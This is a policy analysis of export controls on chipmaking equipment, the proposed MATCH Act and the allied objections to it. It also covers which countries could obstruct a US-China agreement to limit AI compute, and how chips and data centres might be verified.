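By a rough calculation, the allied delay accounts for well under half of the DUV machines now in China. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 of them and had fewer than half as many at the end of 2023. So at least half arrived after the Dutch rules were in force and the temporary licences had ended. Of the others, some were in China before October 2022 and some were models that the rules never covered.

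It may still account for some of the most useful machines. The models that ASML shipped under temporary licence were among its best, and a lithography machine can work for decades. A prompt ban would have stopped a machine ordered in 2021 as well as one ordered in a panic in 2023, so the order date makes no difference to China's chip production. Only the later order is stockpiling caused by the delay, and no public data separate the two. The evidence does suggest that gaps in the allies' rules mattered more than the time they took to write them.

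### What the MATCH Act would do

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, introduced in both the U.S. Senate and the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, targets the equipment that the earlier rules left out. Both bills contain the main provisions.

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials would have to list the equipment and factories the bill covers. They would start talks immediately with every ally that makes such equipment. After 90 days they would brief Congress on progress and possible incentives, which might include compensation for lost sales. After 150 days the United States would tighten its own controls and decide whether each ally had matched them. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

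Both versions cover all immersion DUV machines, including older models. They also cover tools that etch and fill tiny vertical holes through silicon, which manufacturers need to stack high-bandwidth memory. More generally, the bill covers equipment that China cannot yet make in comparable quality and quantity. The Senate version defines a sufficient quantity as 75% of demand in China and the other countries the bill targets.

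The bill's controls would apply to all of China except existing foreign-owned factories. Present rules depend more on the buyer and what it makes, so a company can order a machine for an older factory and then use it elsewhere. The bill also has stricter rules for certain companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* counts five Chinese semiconductor companies that would become restricted by law, including SMIC and Huawei.

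Servicing would also need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, spare-part installation, software updates, training and telephone advice. This is the harshest part of the bill for Chinese chipmakers because it applies to machines they already own. It would also reduce the benefit of stockpiling, since a machine gradually becomes less useful if nobody can calibrate it.

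If an ally did not match the controls, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to that ally's machines. It already claims authority over some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or were produced with American technology. The bill would extend this authority to machines with any American content, or with a chip made using American software or equipment, which covers nearly every modern machine. The Commerce Department could also restrict the American components a foreign machine needs. ASML makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so the United States can block the supply of these Dutch machines, much as the Netherlands can block the American policy.

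The two versions differ in how much choice they leave the president. Under the House bill as introduced, the controls take effect automatically for any ally that has not complied. Under the Senate bill, officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security, so a president who wanted to keep negotiating could withhold that certification. The House version would expire after five years, while the Senate version has no end date.

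The sponsors have both security and commercial reasons. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) describes the current rules as a patchwork that Beijing evades through front companies, and complains that they are stricter for American companies than for allied ones. In Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Congressman Bill Huizenga argues that China is using American and allied equipment to modernize its military. The growth in China's stock of DUV machines supports the claim that the existing rules leave a large gap. The commercial complaint is also fair, but an ally can reasonably ask which motive would decide a disputed case.

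### The bill in Congress

The MATCH Act had not become law by 3 December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The chairmen of three House committees called for this on 12 November, and two weeks later a spokeswoman for Ricketts said she expected it to happen, according to Zhang. The Senate Banking Committee is responsible for the Senate version of the act. Its chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

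Support grew in November after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was an agent. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the MATCH Act would not directly restrict Nvidia's sales. However, the act is moving through Congress alongside bills that would. Republican leaders also have reason to hurry, since this is their last chance to write the terms themselves. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

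The MATCH Act is likely but not certain to pass. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass. That estimate is for the group of bills, and the MATCH Act faces foreign opposition that the others do not. Its final wording is also undecided. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 in April to approve its version, which gives allies 240 days.

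If President Trump signed the Senate version in late December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027 and the extension in late August. Chinese chipmakers would then have had more than sixteen months to prepare since the bill first appeared, longer than the gap in 2022 and 2023. Both versions require officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling if they extend the deadline, but neither bans shipments during the first 150 days.

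Some stockpiling has already begun, by the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to IO+. ASML's figures show no general rush, however. China provided 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, well below the level of 2024. (The percentage has fallen partly because the AI boom has raised ASML's sales elsewhere.)

### What the Netherlands objects to

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding what can be exported from the Netherlands. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures, meaning rules that the United States applies to goods exported from another country, "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands does not object to export controls as such, and has restricted ASML's sales to China several times since 2019.

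It also has a lot to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a complete ban on servicing in China would cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. These losses are surprisingly large for servicing alone. Servicing and upgrades bring in about a quarter of ASML's revenue worldwide, so if China paid for a fifth of that, losing it would cut total revenue by only 5%. Dassen's estimate presumably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

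A loss of that size would hurt ASML but not threaten its survival, as long as demand stays strong elsewhere. The company has already absorbed a fall in China's share of its sales from 36% to about 20% in two years. A longer-term worry, according to Hindustan Times, is that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps ASML and other toolmakers ahead of Chinese rivals.

Dassen also argues that a ban would make China develop its own machines faster. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But China was already subsidizing these companies before the controls, so the figure does not show how much the controls contributed. A more specific risk is that a Chinese company would take over maintaining ASML's machines, hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they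 work.

America's own policy on chip sales to China strengthens the Dutch objection. In late 2025 the Trump administration cleared Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. It has since approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. The Netherlands can fairly ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines, which many factories use to make chips for cars and household goods, while American companies are allowed to sell AI chips.

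One answer is that approved sales do not always lead to deliveries, and Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero. Another is that there is a strategic reason to treat chips and tools differently, because tools let a buyer make its own chips instead of having to keep buying them. But the members of Congress behind the MATCH Act mostly want to stop the chip sales too, so the inconsistency seems to be in the president's policy, and he would be the one asking the Dutch to comply.

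On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government's focus was "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The Netherlands, an American ally, was openly opposing an American bill, but it had not sided with China. Its relations with Beijing had been poor since 2025, when it took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia and China responded by blocking exports of the company's chips, which European carmakers needed. The Dutch learned from that dispute how quickly China can hurt European industry.

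If the act passes, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, could still press the Trump administration not to implement it. He told reporters that the EU did not want to see the act implemented "and that is a choice that the administration can make", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The Senate bill would leave the administration that choice, but the House bill would give it much less discretion. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

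### The EU, Japan and China

Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing *Politico*, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November. Germany has its own companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination and said there was no leakage under Europe's existing controls. That may be true of the machines the controls cover, but China more than doubled its stock of DUV machines while those controls were in force.

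France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the act harmed European companies, but did not say what it would be. One option is the EU's blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. The EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran because they cared more about the American market. ASML would be in a worse position, since it needs American parts as well as American customers.

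The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets it impose tariffs or restrict access to public contracts when another country tries to force a policy change. At a meeting in Paris, President Macron called the American approach coercion, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*. Using the instrument would require the support of a large majority of EU governments and could endanger the trade deal that the EU and the United States reached in 2025. The threat may be useful in the talks, but a majority seems unlikely to risk a tariff war over one company's sales to China.

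Japan has at least as much at stake commercially as the Netherlands, since Tokyo Electron earns a bigger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan's 2023 rules applied to exports in general and did not name China, which let it satisfy Washington while denying that it was targeting anyone. Japan also depends on Chinese minerals. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned that further limits on selling and servicing chip equipment could bring retaliation, and Toyota worried about losing access to materials for its cars. Japan therefore has the same reasons as the Netherlands to delay, but it relies on the United States for its defence against China, so openly confronting Washington would be riskier for it.

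China has called the MATCH Act "technological terrorism". *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected as early as July to adding the chip measures to the defence bill. China's most effective means of retaliation is probably its control over rare earths and other minerals. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, shortly after the United States had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Within weeks both governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year. The suspension showed China that retaliation can delay an American control. It also showed the allies that Washington may trade away a policy it asked them to support.

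### Does coercion shorten the stall?

Since 2019, the United States has used both persuasion and coercion with allied toolmakers. It first used persuasion when ASML planned to ship China an extreme ultraviolet machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block. American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment and pressed it to act, according to Amuse on X. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML has never shipped such a machine to China. This worked without any public threat, but the technology was new and China had not yet bought it, so neither ASML nor its Chinese customers had an established business to lose.

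The two older immersion models are a better test. The United States first relied on an agreement in 2022 and 2023, but the Dutch left these models out of their controls. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to sales of them to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring Dutch export licenses for both models, and ASML again applied to its own government for permission.

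The Dutch took almost eleven months to write their rules each time, so coercion did not speed them up. However, American controls applied to the most worrying sales in the meantime. Coercion may also have given the Dutch a reason to act, since adopting their own rule let them regain control over the licences. In December 2024, the United States rewarded the Netherlands and Japan for having suitable controls of their own by exempting them from a new rule on foreign-made chip equipment. The MATCH Act would similarly allow the Commerce Department to lift its controls once an ally's rules had the same effect.

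The United States has tried before to impose its export controls on allied companies. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American controls to equipment that European companies made under American licence. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the controls in November, after the allies agreed to study tighter rules on strategic trade. The controls failed to stop the pipeline, but the quarrel did no permanent damage, since the allies cooperated on stricter CoCom controls later in the decade.

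The United States has more leverage over chip equipment than it had over the pipeline. ASML cannot easily replace its American light sources, and its largest customers depend on American chip designers. European governments could order ASML to keep supplying China, as they ordered the pipeline companies to deliver, but it would then risk losing the parts it needs for every other customer. So the MATCH Act would probably stop most new sales quickly if the administration enforced it. It would also be a more credible threat than the Battle Act, because punishing an ally under the Battle Act meant weakening a military partner, while extending export controls would stop the sales directly.

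The drawbacks would take longer to appear. Toolmakers would have a reason to design American parts out of their machines, although replacing the light sources or removing every chip made with American technology would take many years. American officials would also need Dutch help to enforce the rules, because ASML has the records of where its machines are and what condition they are in, and Dutch customs officers inspect the shipments. A government that thinks the rules are illegitimate can comply with them fully and still offer no help beyond what they require.

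How much cooperation would suffer depends on whether the allies believe in the purpose of the controls. Britain broke with CoCom over the stricter list for China because it thought that list was pointless, but it stayed in the committee because it still supported the other controls. The Netherlands and the EU accept limits on the most advanced machines and have recently added to their own lists. They are much less convinced of the need to restrict older DUV machines, since China uses them to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, mostly for consumer electronics and cars. A narrower demand, such as a ban on servicing machines only in factories that make AI chips, would cost ASML less and might get an agreement sooner. But American officials would find it harder to enforce, because a chipmaker can move machines and engineers between factories.

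## Who could block or undermine a US-China compute agreement?

The Dutch and Japanese governments stalled over controls aimed at China. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, but if they agreed to limit their own compute, they would need help from many of the same countries, and from others that host data centres or train AI models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

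The dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 do not limit compute. The two governments have not said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what each would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other.

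In a November speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he did not expect the unwritten understanding on military AI reached at the Shenzhen meeting to affect the competition for AI supremacy. China's foreign ministry was more cautious. In its account of the meeting, it mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

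On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In late November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how their understanding on military AI would work or who would monitor it.

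None of these statements caps the number of chips, limits training runs or lets anyone inspect a data centre. American officials have also resisted anything broader. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

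A compute agreement is therefore hypothetical, and third countries have had little reason to take a position on one. Their likely behaviour has to be inferred from what they control, what they would lose and what they have said about related matters. The last two columns of this table are inferred.

| States | What they control | How they could undermine a limit | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
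| Netherlands, Japan | Chipmaking tools and materials | Sell tools to countries outside the agreement | Years |
| Taiwan, South Korea | Advanced chips and memory | Sell to outsiders, or keep production records closed | Months |
| Gulf states, EU members | Data-centre sites | Rent out chips, or turn inspectors away | Days to weeks |
| France, South Korea, the UAE and others | Their own AI developers | Train models above the ceiling | Days to weeks |

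### Makers of tools, chips and memory

The Netherlands has the best-known supply veto, but its effects would be slow. If the Dutch let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to a country outside the agreement, that country would still need a factory, which takes years to build, and engineers who can run it. Few companies have managed this. The Dutch could also withhold ASML's sales records, which would hurt a cap on chip production much more than an agreement that relied on data-centre inspections.

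The Dutch government has stated a position on American export controls, but not on a compute agreement. During his November visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, signed up to a joint statement in which the Netherlands and China backed a role for the United Nations in governing military AI and agreed to keep talking about export controls, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Elbalad. The Dutch would probably object more to learning the terms of a compute limit after Washington and Beijing had settled them than to the limit itself. They might ask for a UN process in return for their help, but Kratsios has ruled that out.

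Japan makes chipmaking materials as well as tools. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, produce about half of the world's silicon wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. Chipmakers use up wafers continuously, so Japan could disrupt production much sooner than the Netherlands could. But withholding wafers would reduce the number of new chips, as a compute agreement is meant to do. Japan could threaten to withhold wafers to extract concessions from Washington, but it would have to keep selling them to defeat the limit itself.

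Taiwan has the most to fear from a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on TSMC gives other countries a reason to defend the island, which China claims. A cap on chip production that China helped to write would reduce TSMC's sales and might weaken that protection. Money might not be enough compensation, so Taiwan is the supplier most likely to want a security guarantee.

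Taiwan could refuse to let inspectors into TSMC's factories, but it depends on American weapons and TSMC depends on American customers. So Taiwan seems more likely to appeal quietly to its supporters in Congress than to refuse openly. China would also object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Nuclear inspections suggest a way around this objection, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades even though Taiwan is not a member.

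South Korea would face pressure from both the US and China, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China that rely on American tools. For now, Seoul can tell each power that it fears retaliation from the other, but it would lose that excuse if both wanted the same thing. Its main objection would probably be lost income, since chips are South Korea's largest export. A side-payment could make up for that more easily than it could ease Taiwan's fears.

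### Pax Silica

Most of these suppliers already belong to Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for chips, AI and minerals that depend less on China. The first signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* describes their signatures as non-binding.

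Greece, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland and Norway then joined Pax Silica. In June 2026 the US under-secretary of state Jacob Helberg, who designed the group, announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands and Germany had joined. According to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), he expected five more countries to sign that week, including Argentina and Kazakhstan. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presents membership as a way to keep the country's leading role in the chip industry.

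Sources differ on how many members Pax Silica has. In October, *Pax Silica* (2026), a column on the Philippine news site Philstar, counted 24 signatory countries, including the Philippines. A month later, the same site's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reported that Manila still expected to sign a framework agreement by the end of the year. Taiwan takes part but is not a signatory, though it has issued a joint statement with the United States on the founding declaration, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

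On 15 November ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including the means of producing them, from "hostile actors", and to set up working groups on issues such as supply chains and AI security. They did not promise to share sales records or limit anyone's chips. CEPA's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China* had earlier described the group's commitments as vague. The new declaration adds definitions and working groups but few obligations.

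The Netherlands, Germany, the EU and Taiwan are not among the ten. Washington may simply not have invited them, since the signing took place at a "Founders Retreat". But the group's newest declaration still lacks the signatures of the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

Pax Silica could help a compute agreement by giving American officials an existing channel to the governments whose records and export licences they would need. But its members joined expecting to sell more, gain access to American technology and rely less on China. Washington would be asking them to make fewer chips, or sell to fewer buyers, under a plan agreed with Beijing. Some would welcome calmer relations between the two powers, while others would reasonably feel that the terms they joined on had changed.

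Membership has not protected countries from American controls either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the United States announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore would need a licence.

### Countries that host data centres

The rule announced on 16 November also covers Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington evidently already treats countries that host data centres as a gap in its controls. They would also be a gap in a compute agreement, because a developer facing a limit at home could rent chips abroad.

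The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else about 5%, according to an estimate from October 2025. The figures are more than a year old and will miss undisclosed installations, but they are good enough to show that the United States and China together have roughly nine tenths of the total. They understate American influence, because American companies own or operate many of the large data centres in other countries.

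The Gulf states are trying to increase their share of AI compute. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates would build a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 200 megawatts. At the usual rate of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that first stage would hold about 200,000. The Emirates and their neighbours see AI as a source of income that could outlast oil, so a limit on new data centres would cost them more than a limit on training runs.

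The United States can stop more chips from reaching the Gulf by refusing export licences, but it has less control over chips already there. A host government controls the site, the power supply and the entry of inspectors. In an extreme case it could seize the machines, though it would then lose spare parts, software support and any chance of buying the next generation of chips. The Emirates and Qatar have both signed the San Francisco Declaration, and they have more to gain from American chips than from defying the United States. They seem more likely to bargain over how many data centres they may keep than to reject an agreement.

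Trump may reduce the hosts' importance. On 20 November he said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he admitted he had not discussed this with his advisers. A ban would reverse the exemption his Commerce Department had announced four days earlier. It would leave fewer American chips outside the United States, but it would also encourage the hosts to buy Chinese ones unless China agreed to withhold them.

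The European Commission wants to build "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not prohibit such models. EU governments would have to accept much stricter rules than their own law if they joined an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

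### What a country outside the agreement could train

Even a small share of the world's chips can be a large capability if it is held outside the agreement, because the draft's ceiling applies to each training run and not to a country's total. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. (The earlier figure of 10¹⁵ a second assumed faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chip.) A training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would then take about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29,000 chips for one day or 1,000 chips for 29 days.

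| H100-equivalents | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The assumed speed is realistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The model's published size and training data imply a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out to 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so a company with that many could have broken the draft's ceiling two years ago.

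The number of countries that could undermine an agreement therefore depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. Suppose the world has ten million H100-equivalents, which is probably too low. A country with a thousandth of them would have 10,000 and could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Dozens of countries and many private companies could do that. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, a country would need 100,000 working chips, connected to one another and free of other tasks. Far fewer could do that, and their sites would be much easier to find.

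South Korea is one of the few third countries that could block or undermine a US-China compute agreement. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and several large companies. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, a single developer using all of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days. South Korea's memory makers also give it a veto over chip supply, but buying their cooperation would not address the country's growing capacity to train models outside the agreement.

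France has fewer chips but a well-established developer, Mistral, which in 2025 announced plans for a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. These could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. ASML, the leading Dutch toolmaker, became Mistral's largest shareholder the same year, so it now has a financial interest in European AI development as well. The United Arab Emirates, Canada, Japan, India and Israel also have companies or institutes that train their own models. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but its American parent company controls the chips.

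To rival the leading developers, a country needs skilled researchers, good data and experience running large clusters as well as chips, and most of these countries are well behind the American and Chinese leaders. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is also modest by current standards, since outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twenty times that. A single breach of the ceiling might therefore do little harm. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three a year, on common estimates. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a country with 10,000 chips could train it in a month.

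Countries with their own developers would also have a principled objection. The United States and China would keep the models they had already trained, while everyone else would have to stop before catching up. India made a similar complaint about the test ban, and Pakistan makes one about fissile material. According to the Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*, Helberg has called digital sovereignty, countries' wish to control their own technology, "backward and counterproductive". That remark would give French or Indian officials reason to suspect that a ceiling was also meant to keep their countries as customers.

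Russia would be a smaller threat to an agreement than its role in arms control suggests. Sanctions have left it with few advanced chips, and its vote in consensus forums would not stop an agreement that the United States and China carried out themselves.

### Could Washington and Beijing overrule the rest?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, expect the United States and China to bring nearly every other country into an agreement. One reason is that an agreement between the two would cover nine tenths of the world's AI computing power from the start. They could also refuse chips, markets and military protection to a country that would not join, and that country could not turn to one power to escape pressure from the other.

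The nuclear collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe is a partial precedent. American and Soviet pressure helped keep most countries from building nuclear weapons, but Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built them anyway. Whether that counts as success depends on how much damage one more country with the technology can do. The world has lived with four more nuclear powers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, but if MIRI's researchers are right that one superhuman system could be catastrophic, their plan has to work much better than the nuclear effort did.

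Others think middle powers, countries with less weight than the United States or China but some influence of their own, can act together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case at Davos in January 2026, warning that countries without a seat at the table would be "on the menu". In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues propose that a group of middle powers restrict AI development among themselves and then use trade controls to pressure countries outside the group, including the two superpowers. MIRI wants the same halt but in the reverse order, starting with the superpowers.

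The middle powers have the means to obstruct an agreement, since the United States and China would need many years to replace Dutch lithography, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. They have been less able to act together. Several EU governments supported the Netherlands against the MATCH Act, but Japan has avoided a public quarrel with Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power, and that a divided Europe suits American strategy. The middle powers' goals also differ, since the Dutch want sales, Taiwan wants protection and the Emirates want chips.

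If the middle powers did unite, an agreement might be easier to reach. In the earlier example, the deal failed because C and D each demanded 12. If they had bargained together, an equal split of the surplus would have given them a joint payment of 14, which A and B could afford. Bargaining jointly would also remove each supplier's reason to sign last. But if the suppliers could not agree on how to share the 14, they would face the same deadlock as before.

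MIRI's researchers are probably right about most countries, which have few chips and no input that the great powers need. Their view is much weaker for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, because sanctions severe enough to force those four to comply would also damage the chip supply of whoever imposed them. They also assume that the United States and China would stay on the same side for years, but in November 2026 the two were still using chips against each other. China threatened countermeasures over the new rule on overseas data centres, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

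## Can verification reduce a holdout's power?

A US-China agreement on compute would probably begin with some of these countries outside it, and its members would have to judge how much to worry about them. Some of a holdout's power comes from the members' uncertainty about this. In the example of A, B and C, C could demand a lot in return for joining because A and B expected it to pull ahead if it stayed out. If A and B could establish that C had too few chips to pull ahead, the deal might be worth having without C.

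Verification means checking whether a state's conduct matches its promises or claims. How much it helps with a holdout depends on who has to reveal what. To confirm that C is too small to matter, A and B need information about C, which C has no duty to give them. To convince C that they are keeping their word, A and B have to reveal information about themselves to an outsider. If C joins on conditions, inspectors have to check C too, so C will bargain over what they may see.

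### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which officials record each AI chip at the fabrication plant and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and a factory whose output nobody could track would have to stop making AI chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt all production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no state could build a secret factory for advanced chips today, given the size and complexity of the plant.

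This judgement covers technical feasibility but not legal or commercial objections. A complete count would also need production records from the chip and memory makers, so those suppliers would keep their veto.

The count would also need protection against cheating at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips with an added security processor that reports on or restricts their use. It suggests stationing a representative of each major bloc at the production sites and thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. This sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if a manufacturer secretly included 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if it included 100.

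Export controls offer a rough test of how well governments track chips after a sale, and the record is poor. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But those controls did not require anyone to track chips after delivery, so a system built to do that should do better.

One way to track chips is to time their replies to messages from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness as each chip's use of a secret key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

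The American chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. The proposed Chip Security Act, which The Standard describes as a response to the diversion of legally exported chips, would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing.

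Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its location tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, about half a per cent of the world's AI chips. This shows that tracking works with willing customers, but it would be much harder if a government tried to fake its chips' locations.

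### Finding the chips that already exist

Counting chips at the factory would miss the millions already in use. Members would declare most of theirs when they joined, and other states would then want to know which chips those members had left out.

Most advanced AI chips can be traced to their owners using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

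Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, but it was looking only for large sites. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

States outside the agreement would declare nothing, so members would have to rely on satellites and spies. Satellites can spot data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing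 distinctive on the outside.

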